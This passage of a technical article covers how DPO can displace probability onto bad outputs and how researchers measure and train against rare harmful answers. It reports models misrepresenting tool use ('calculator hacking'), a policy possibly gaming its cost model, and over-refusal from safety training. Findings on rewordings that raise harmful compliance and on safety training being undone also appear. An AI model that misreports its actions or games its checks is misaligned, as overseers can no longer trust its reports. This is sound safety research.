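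Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. They show that the DPO loss can be rewritten to include a regulariser, a term that restrains changes to the policy, and that standard DPO oversimplifies this term. Restoring the full regulariser removes the underdetermination, and their method uses an efficient approximation of the full regulariser.

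In practice, the preferred output's probability often falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a reference model that has three possible outputs, one of which is missing from the data. The first row below uses that paper's probabilities, and the other two show possible results of training.

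| | Rejected output | Preferred output | Output missing from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After displacement | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| With the pair's total held constant | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.30 |

Both trained policies favour the preferred output over the rejected one by about five to one, so both separate the training data perfectly. If the missing output is bad, the displaced policy gives a bad answer 90% of the time, up from 70% before training.

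Such results are easy to reach because the loss measures separation in logarithms, so it depends on the factor by which each probability changes. If a preferred output starts at a probability of 0.30, training can raise that probability by a factor of at most about 3.3, but it can lower a rejected output's probability by any factor. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss can therefore keep falling as the rejected output's probability approaches zero, regardless of what happens to the preferred output.

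Razin and colleagues trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
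| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

The first case is harmless, since the model still agrees. In the others, some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

Bad outputs can survive good separation because of how a language model chooses words. It scores each word by multiplying that word's vector with the model's current internal state. Training on one preference pair moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's.

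Suppose the vectors have two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis, with "No" at (−2, 1), "Never" at (−2.5, 3) and "Yes" at (2, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (0.5, −2), which points away from emphasis and slightly towards agreement. Moving the internal state in that direction changes the score of "Yes" by +1, "No" by −3 and "Never" by −7.25. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. (Training also adjusts the vectors for "No" and "Never" themselves, which partly offsets the fall in "No".)

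For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure how similar the model's internal states are for the two outputs:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle h^+,h^-\rangle-\|h^+\|^2$$

Here $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the sums of the internal states over the tokens of the preferred and rejected outputs. The first term is large when the model represents the two outputs similarly. In experiments on subsets of 512 pairs, higher scores went with larger falls in the preferred output's probability, and on subsets with low scores the preferred outputs became more likely. Similarity in wording between the two outputs didn't predict the falls.

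The same thing can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, and labeled refusals as preferred over answers that complied. The models were already fairly safe, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, although the training was meant only to encourage refusals.

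Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. The method worked with up to 15% of the data, but not with more. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of preferred outputs also raised refusal rates, but by less.

Displacement can be harmless. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers on the problem, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls it a critical issue, but DPO usually improves a model's answers. Im and colleagues offer an explanation based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but the log-probability that fell most in each answer had typically dropped by about 10, which makes that token about 22,000 times less likely. One such token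 makes the exact answer very improbable, but the model may still write nearly the same answer with a different word in its place.

Im and colleagues reduce displacement with a penalty on changes to the pair's total probability:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)+\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)^2$$

In the three-output example, the total falls from 0.70 to 0.12 after displacement, which gives a penalty of 3.1λ. In the last row of the table, the total stays at 0.70, so there is no penalty. For real answers, the penalty uses probabilities adjusted for length. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this version raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by more than 20% in relative terms. But the penalty only protects the total, so probability can still move from one unseen output to a worse one.

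It is hard to predict where displaced probability will go. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that it can flow to outputs that were already likely, even if nobody preferred them. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether pushing down rejected outputs steers the policy in a consistent direction. They checked whether, at earlier stages of training, that push made the final model's answers more likely. They found no clear effect for prompts similar to the training prompts. For related but different prompts, the push made the final answers less likely early in training and more likely later. A theory of one training step may therefore predict the outcome of a whole run poorly.

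Reweighting the training data doesn't solve displacement, because the outputs that gain probability aren't in the data. A top-weighted objective might even increase displacement if the top-scored bad output closely resembles the good ones, since similar pairs cause the most displacement. Taking new samples during training is more promising, because displacement can make a rare bad output common enough that new samples will probably include it. A top-weighted objective can then penalise that output if it scores high. Reinforcement learning already samples from the current policy, so it lowers the probability of such outputs when the reward model rates them below average.

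### Severe failures hidden by labels and averages

Bad outputs can also survive when the data include all of them and training doesn't change the probability of any output outside the pairs. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts, each with five good and five bad outputs, which gives 25 good-bad pairs per prompt. One policy ranks every pair correctly on 997 prompts but puts all five bad outputs above all five good ones on the other three. A second policy misorders one pair on each of 75 prompts. Both have 75 misordered pairs and an average AUC of 0.997. But a user who enters one of the three prompts the first policy fails on is likely to get a bad answer, while the second policy ranks most pairs correctly on every prompt.

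A top-weighted objective helps here. Under the *p*-norm push with *p* = 2, each failed prompt has a loss of 5 × 5², or 125, so the first policy has a total loss of 375, compared with 75 for the second. The two losses differ because the data contain the bad outputs and those outputs score high.

Averaging also gives more weight to the most common comparisons. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three outputs and a policy with only one adjustable number, so raising the first output's probability lowers the second's. With some mixtures of comparisons, DPO put the outputs in the wrong order and reduced the average reward below its level before training, but the average reward rose when each pair was compared ten times. A large language model is far more flexible, but it also shares its parameters among many prompts. If a few dangerous prompts conflict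 with many ordinary ones, the ordinary ones have more influence on the total loss.

Two-way labels similarly leave out severity. Suppose a policy has 100 misordered pairs, of which 99 involve a careless answer and one involves an answer 10,000 times as harmful. Correcting the 99 careless ones removes only about 1% of the harm, but it improves AUC almost as much as correcting all 100 would.

A top-weighted objective makes the right correction only if the dangerous answer outranks more good outputs than the careless answers do. If a careless answer ranks first and the dangerous one ranks just above the lowest good output, training mainly pushes down the careless answer, even though the policy may still occasionally produce the dangerous one.

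## How often trained models still produce harmful outputs

A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply if someone sends the same request again, because each answer is a new random sample. Most safety tests sample only one or a few answers per request, so they can easily miss harmful outputs that still have a low probability after training. Several research groups have tried to measure how often these outputs occur, by sampling far more answers or by estimating their probability indirectly.

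### The same request 10,000 times

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. One request asks for help writing an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The requests were sent without any jailbreak (wording designed to get round safety training).

The researchers collected one "greedy" answer per request, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, and then 10,000 random samples. Another language model scored how much each answer helped with the request, from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

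| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These percentages are shares of requests, not of answers. The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B includes requests that the model answered harmfully only once in 10,000 samples. A request that drew no harmful answers in that many samples could still have a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000.

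More sampling can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request the order reversed. This can happen when one model fails often on a few requests and the other fails rarely on many. Suppose one model fails half the time on 5% of requests, and another fails once in 2,000 tries on 60% of them. With one sample per request, the first model would fail on 2.5% of requests and the second on 0.03%. With 10,000 samples, the first would fail at least once on 5% of requests and the second on about 60%, although the first would still give far more harmful answers overall.

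The results don't show whether pairwise or top-weighted training leaves fewer harmful outputs, because the models also differ in their data, size and other training. Olmo 3, which was trained with DPO, had the lowest rates, but DPO may not be the reason.

Mistakes by the judge are a bigger problem here than in an ordinary test. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, then taking 10,000 samples per request would produce at least one false alarm on 63% of requests, even for a model that never failed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives reason to worry about such mistakes. Repeating unmodified requests 100 times substantially raised the reported rate of harmful answers, but the rate varied sharply between evaluation procedures. Some procedures can count an incoherent answer as harmful because it contains no refusal.

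The number of samples needed depends on how rare the failures are. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that tests with one to three samples per request systematically underestimate the risk. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), estimates settled after about 20 to 50 samples, and the paper suggests stopping once they do. Stopping then may work for failures that occur in a few percent of answers. But 50 samples will almost always miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tries, so the estimate will settle at zero.

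### Estimating a rare failure from 500 samples

Ten thousand samples for each of 313 requests means more than three million answers per model. Importance sampling is a cheaper way to estimate the same probabilities. The researchers draw answers from a different model, called the proposal model, which produces harmful answers much more often. They then give each harmful answer a weight that corrects for this:

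$$\hat P=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here *p* is the probability of the answer under the model being tested, *q* is its probability under the proposal model, and *h* is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the tested model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the proposal model gives it half the time. The answer would probably never appear in 500 samples from the tested model, but it would appear about 250 times in 500 samples from the proposal model. Each appearance has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which is the correct probability.

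The method works badly if the proposal model rarely gives the harmful answers the tested model would give. Suppose the tested model has two harmful answers, each with a probability of 0.00005, and the proposal model gives one of them half the time and the other once in 100,000 samples. About 99.5% of 500-sample runs would miss the second answer and produce an estimate about half the true value. In the other runs, the second answer's weight of 5 would make the estimate about 100 times too high. The estimate would be right only when averaged over many runs.

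In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the researchers therefore searched for proposal models that kept this variation low. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. However, the comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about much rarer failures. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

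### The effect of ordinary rewording

Estimates that needed less compute made it practical to test many versions of each request. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways without changing the meaning or trying to defeat the safety training. The table shows two of the requests, with the estimated probability of a harmful answer to the original wording and to the worst of the 25 rewordings.

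| Model | Spreading xenophobia: original | Worst rewording | Demeaning someone over gender: original | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% | 1 in 200 billion | 0.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.7 million | 28% | 1 in 7 million | 0.14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% | 0 | 14% |

Picking the worst of 25 rewordings exaggerates the effect of a typical one, and probabilities as small as 1 in 200 billion are very uncertain. But the high probabilities are easy to check, and ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers in fewer tries. A developer who tested only the original wording of the xenophobia request would probably conclude that Phi-4 almost never complies.

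### Forecasting the worst requests

No test can include every request that users will send. Jones and colleagues try to predict how risky the worst untested request will be, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They assume that the riskiest requests follow one of the theory's standard patterns, the Gumbel distribution. If $p_n$ is the highest probability of a harmful output to expect among *n* requests, this gives

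$$-\log p_n=C\,n^{-k}$$

where *C* and *k* are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest requests in the test.

Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one in 100 million chance of producing a harmful output, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in a million chance. The power-of-ten exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −8 to −6. The formula predicts that it will shrink by another quarter with each tenfold increase in requests, to −4.5 for 10,000 requests and about −3.4 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would have about a 1 in 2,400 chance of producing a harmful output.

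They tried this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using requests for help with making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of judging whole answers.

| | Extreme-value forecast | Bell curve fitted to all test requests |
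|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The extreme-value forecast came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by an average of at least about 3.5 powers of ten. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 requests were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

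A developer can use the method to learn that a problem is likely, but not to certify that a model is safe. The method depends on just ten requests. Jones and colleagues also drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, but real users may change what they ask as they learn what a model can do.

The tail-risk researchers made a similar forecast using their own estimates. They used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. For example, if one test request in 1,000 has a failure rate above 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests does too. But they split the rewordings at random, so both groups probably contained versions of the same requests, which made the risk easier to predict than it would be for new requests.

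### Measurements on frontier models

Anthropic has published figures for a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1. Its system card (September 2026) gives results for single answers to clearly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the programming interface, with no system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), 94.67% of answers were harmless, so about 1 in 19 failed. On the claude.ai website, which adds a system prompt, 99.53% were harmless, so about 1 in 210 failed. Anthropic ran both tests without other safeguards that it uses in production, such as real-time monitoring.

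Fable 5.1's failure rate of 5.3% without a system prompt isn't directly comparable to the 1.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, because the requests and the grading were different. Anthropic grades strictly to see more kinds of failure. Many of the answers it flagged discouraged drug use but included practical details, such as how to make an injection safer.

OpenAI has measured how often its models misbehave in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had a new model write a replacement. Automated graders checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about tool use. After each release, the researchers compared the predicted rates with the real ones. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations with reasoning models from GPT-5 to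 GPT-5.4.

The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2. For GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model, although it did better on the behaviours whose rates changed most.

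OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that simulating deployment can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For example, a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, as in importance sampling.

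*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviours without access to a model's weights. The method breaks a rare event into more common ones. For example, it might find the tenth of prompts that produce the longest answers, generate similar prompts, keep the top tenth of those, and repeat. Three such steps reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

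The method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. But Eshra and colleagues tested these two models only for excessively long answers, which waste computing power, and not for dangerous content. They also generated the prompts artificially and caution that the probabilities don't show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### From failure rates to failures per day

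A failure rate of one in a million gives an average of one failure a day at a million requests a day, and 1,000 at a billion. A behaviour that occurs 1 in 200,000 times, the limit of what OpenAI's method can measure, would occur 5,000 times a day at a billion requests a day.

Calculating these figures requires a failure rate for all requests, but the StrongREJECT results cover only harmful ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the model fails on one in 10,000 of those, the overall failure rate is one in ten million, or 100 failures a day if the model gets a billion requests a day. However, people who want a harmful answer can keep asking until they get one, unless the provider notices and blocks them.

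The number of failures also doesn't measure how serious they are. At a billion turns a day, GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking would mean about 350,000 cases a day, most of them probably harmless. One answer with workable instructions for a biological weapon could do more damage than all of them. The StrongREJECT judge also rates how well an answer serves the request, not how much damage would follow. In one published example, it gave a score of 0.75, enough to count as harmful, to an answer that offered only "general steps" for making a fake passport.

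## Training objectives aimed at the worst outputs

Developers who care more about harm than about ranking order can include harm directly in the training objective. To do this, they need a number for how much harm an answer does, written *H(x, y)* below, which is zero for a harmless answer. The objective can then limit the average harm, the chance of a harmful answer, or the average harm among the worst answers. The choice matters because the best model by one measure may not be the best by another.

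### Two models compared

Suppose model A does harm of size 1 in 1% of its answers, and model B does harm of size 1,000 in 0.01%. All their other answers are harmless.

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that do harm | 1% | 0.01% | B |
| Expected harm per answer | 0.01 | 0.1 | A |
| Average harm in the worst 1% of answers | 1 | 10 | A |
| Average harm in the worst 0.01% of answers | 1 | 1,000 | A |

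B fails a hundredth as often as A, but each failure is a thousand times as bad, so B's expected harm is ten times A's.

The last two rows show the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average harm over the worst fraction of outcomes. Every answer in A's worst 1% has a harm of 1, so the average is 1. In B's worst 1%, one answer in a hundred has a harm of 1,000 and the rest are harmless, so the average is 10.

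CVaR and expected harm can also rank models differently. A third model that does harm of 5 in 10% of its answers has an expected harm of 0.5, five times B's, but its CVaR over the worst 1% is 5, half of B's. Expected harm is the natural measure when damage adds up, as with small billing errors. CVaR makes more sense when many small harms are tolerable but one severe harm is not, perhaps because it is irreversible.

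### Putting a price on severity

The simplest objective subtracts expected harm from the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\lambda H(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The weight λ sets how much reward the developer would give up to avoid one unit of harm. During reinforcement learning, the harm term pushes down the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its harm. It therefore pushes down each of B's failures 1,000 times as hard as each of A's, although B's failures occur a hundredth as often.

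OpenAI used graded severity in training GPT-5, but multiplied safety and helpfulness instead of subtracting harm. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain, one score *s* runs from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the safety policy to 1 for full compliance. Another score *h*, also from 0 to 1, measures helpfulness, and the reward is

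$$r=h\cdot s$$

A detailed answer with *h* = 0.9 and a borderline violation at *s* = 0.5 earns 0.45. A refusal that explains the danger and suggests a safe alternative might have *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, which earns 0.6. The model can therefore learn to help partially with a risky request instead of complying fully or refusing outright.

However, the reward can't fall below zero, so it doesn't distinguish a serious violation from a catastrophic one. Suppose every answer has *h* = 1, A's failures have *s* = 0.5, and B's have *s* = 0. The failures lower A's average reward by 0.005 and B's by 0.0001, which makes B look fifty times better even though it does ten times the harm.

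Yuan and colleagues tested the reward by comparing two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in safety training. The new version was trained with the reward, while the baseline learned when to refuse. Human reviewers compared the two versions' answers to prompts from a random set of 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, using their own judgement of safety instead of OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, against 87% for the baseline, and found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the baseline more helpful in 30%. The new version's share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower than the baseline's.

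The failures also became milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of those from the older model o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new reward may explain only part of the gap.

### Caps on average harm

A developer can set a limit on harm instead of a price. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model *c* for harmfulness, then solves

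$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le\tau$$

In practice, training maximises *r* − λ*c* and adjusts λ along the way. As *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, λ rises when the average cost exceeds the limit, which gives cost more weight in the next update. When the average is below the limit, λ falls, which weakens the pressure to reduce harm further.

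According to *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the cost model learns from pairs in which labellers chose the safer output, plus a label marking each output safe or unsafe. The pairs enter a Bradley-Terry loss, and the labels push costs above zero for unsafe outputs and below zero for safe ones. The gap in cost between two outputs therefore reflects how many labellers would agree on which is more harmful, not how much more damage it does. Comparing A and B properly would require severity ratings.

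Negative costs create another problem, because very safe answers can cancel out unsafe ones. If nine answers each cost −2 and a tenth costs 15, the average is −0.3, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation" and replaces each cost with max(*c*, 0), so that safe answers no longer offset unsafe ones. Near the end of training, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with a few under the modified method.

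Safe RLHF also doesn't guarantee that the trained policy meets its cost limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee, but only for the average cost, so low-cost outputs can still offset high-cost ones.

### Caps on the probability of harm

A chance constraint limits how often harm exceeds some threshold *t*:

$$P\big(H(x,y)>t\big)\le\alpha$$

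Whether A or B passes depends on the threshold. Only B passes if at most 0.1% of answers may do any harm, while only A passes if at most 0.001% may do harm above 10.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, apply this idea to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They want to stop new training from undoing earlier safety training, so they measure degradation, *d*, as the fall in the log-probability of a known safe answer. They prove that a limit on average degradation can still allow serious failures. For example, if *d* averages 0.05, it can still exceed 1 on almost 5% of examples.

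For training, they replace the count of failures with a surrogate, a ramp that is never lower than the count:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(1+b(d_i-t),\,0\big)\le\alpha$$

Entesari and Fazlyab set *t* to 0.1, *b* to 10 and α to 0.05. With these values, each term simplifies to the ramp 10 × max(*d*, 0), so the constraint limits average degradation to 0.005, counting any improvement as zero. Every degraded example has the same weight, however large its degradation. They also describe an exponential version, which would give the worst examples the most weight, but their main experiments use the ramp.

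The models first received safety training on 5,000 examples, then learned a new task from 1,000 examples, half of which were harmful. A classifier judged their answers to 700 other harmful prompts. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B when the new task was school mathematics. SafeGrad and AsFT are two of the seven rival defences in the study.

| Training | Answers flagged as harmful | 90th percentile of harm probability | Maths accuracy |
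|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training only | 35.0% | 0.74 | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% | 0.95 | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 0.89 | 54.2% |
| AsFT | 34.8% | 0.74 | 13.8% |
| Chance constraint | 36.0% | 0.78 | 26.7% |

The constraint kept harm close to its earlier level, but the model improved far less in maths than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. The constraint also preserves the model's starting level of safety, even when that level is low. For Llama-3.1-8B, the initial safety training had raised the share of flagged answers from 55% to 79%, and the constraint kept it at about 78% to 79%.

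### Training on the worst fraction

CVaR has a convenient formula that doesn't require sorting the answers. Written for harm, and with α as the fraction of worst answers, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(H)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(H-\eta,0)\big]\Big\}$$

*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) uses an equivalent form for image-style generative models, in which the best η is the threshold where the worst fraction α begins. An answer below the threshold adds nothing to the harm term, and an answer above it adds (*H* − η)/α. If the worst 10% begins at a harm of 2, an answer with a harm of 3 adds 10, and one with a harm of 7 adds 50.

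*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to preference training by updating the policy only on the lowest-reward outputs in each batch. In its experiments, GPT-2, a small early model, was trained to complete film reviews positively. For the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −0.44, compared with −1.16 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The model also became slightly worse at predicting normal positive reviews.

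In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model, Pythia-70M, on several fractions of its worst outputs and tested each version on both narrow and broad tails. Higher scores in the table are better.

| Training used | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
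| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

On safety, focusing on the worst 10% of outputs gave the best results even for the broad tail. On film reviews, it improved the worst completions but seemed to lower the broader average. That decline may be due to chance, because the film review scores had a standard deviation of about 0.25 across five runs.

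Liu and colleagues also trained a single policy that takes α as an input, so that an operator can make it more cautious in a medical service than in a story-writing tool. It scored almost as well as policies trained separately for each α. But the narrowest tail used in training was 10%, so the results provide little evidence about failures as rare as one in 10,000.

### Comparing the whole range of costs

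Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, present a more general constraint, called RAD. It compares the costs of the trained policy's answers with those of the reference model's answers, position by position, after sorting both from lowest to highest:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\big)\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa$$

Here *Q(q)* is the cost that a fraction *q* of answers don't exceed, and κ is the required improvement. Equal weights *w* count every value of *q* alike, while CVaR weights count only the highest-cost answers. The formula ignores values of *q* where the trained policy is worse, so large gains in one part of the range can hide cost increases in another. Chittepu and colleagues say these increases typically approach zero as training converges.

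They trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each version. The table shows the share of answers that the cost model rated safe and the results of comparisons with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts. GPT-4o-mini judged which answer was less harmful, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Method | Safe answers | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
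| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |

Relative to the supervised model, the CVaR version's reduction in the cost of the worst answers was about two-thirds larger than Safe RLHF's, but its reduction in average cost was about 8% smaller. The reward model also scored its answers as more helpful than Safe RLHF's in fewer than half of comparisons.

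The cost model that rated 97% of answers safe was also used in training, so the policy may have learned to give unsafe answers that the model rates as safe. The evidence for better safety is weaker on HarmBench, which used a different judge and new prompts. There, the CVaR version's lead over Safe RLHF was under 4 percentage points, and both methods' percentages varied by 7 or 8 points between runs. Exponential weights, which emphasise the worst outputs without ignoring the rest, gave a clearer lead.

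### Selecting by harm or by score

CVaR selects outputs by harm, while a top-weighted ranking objective selects bad outputs by score. Suppose a careless answer has a harm of 1 and outranks nine of ten good answers, while a dangerous one has a harm of 1,000 and ranks below all ten. Rudin's push with *p* = 4 gives the careless answer a penalty of 6,561 and the dangerous one zero. DisCO, which gives extra weight to high-scored wrong answers, would also concentrate on the careless answer. CVaR over a sufficiently narrow tail selects the dangerous one.

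The two approaches select the same outputs only if the highest-scoring bad outputs are also the most harmful. This can happen when the score measures helpfulness and the request is dangerous, because the most complete instructions score highest and do the most harm. Even then, CVaR depends on how often the policy produces an output, while a push depends on how many good outputs rank below a bad one.

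Training against the lowest-rated outputs and correcting the reward model can target opposite ends of the same ranking. Chaudhary and colleagues used low reward as a stand-in for harm, so their method, like the weighted version of MPO, concentrates on the outputs that the reward model rates lowest. It will never select a dangerous answer that the reward model greatly overrates. Further training of the reward model could correct that rating, provided somebody had labelled the answer bad.

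### The costs of focusing on the tail

Objectives aimed at the worst outputs leave few useful samples to train on. The worst 1% of 100 sampled answers is a single answer, and a model cannot learn directly from failures that were never sampled. In the analysis by Liu and colleagues, part of the variance in estimating the threshold is proportional to (1 − α)/α when the threshold is correct, where α is the fraction of answers in the tail. Narrowing the tail from 10% to 1% therefore takes 11 times as many samples per prompt to keep that part constant.

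Importance sampling can also help. Chaudhary and colleagues describe an earlier reinforcement learning method that uses it to train more often on difficult cases. A policy trained only on its failures sees few examples of success, so they start training on whole batches and gradually narrow to the worst outputs.

A small error rate in harm ratings matters more when training concentrates on a small group of outputs. Suppose a judge wrongly gives one harmless answer in 10,000 a harm rating of 1,000. Model A's measured CVaR over the worst 1% then rises from 1 to about 11. For model B, half the answers with the highest harm ratings are actually harmless, so half the strongest pushes fall on the wrong answers. Uncertain labels cause a similar problem for an extreme push, although here the errors are in the size of the harm.

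Better severity judges would help, but data for building them are scarce. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) reports 106 to 329 harmful prompts in each of four categories, including violence and self-harm, but only 12 to 47 harmful answers. Dividing those answers among several severity levels leaves very few examples of the worst kind. Widening the tail to include more of the bad outputs makes training less sensitive to individual errors, but it also puts less weight on extreme cases.

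A policy can avoid most harm by refusing anything that looks risky. *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) reports that safety training often makes open models refuse too much and lowers their general quality. The CVaR version of RAD is also less helpful, which may be another example of this effect.

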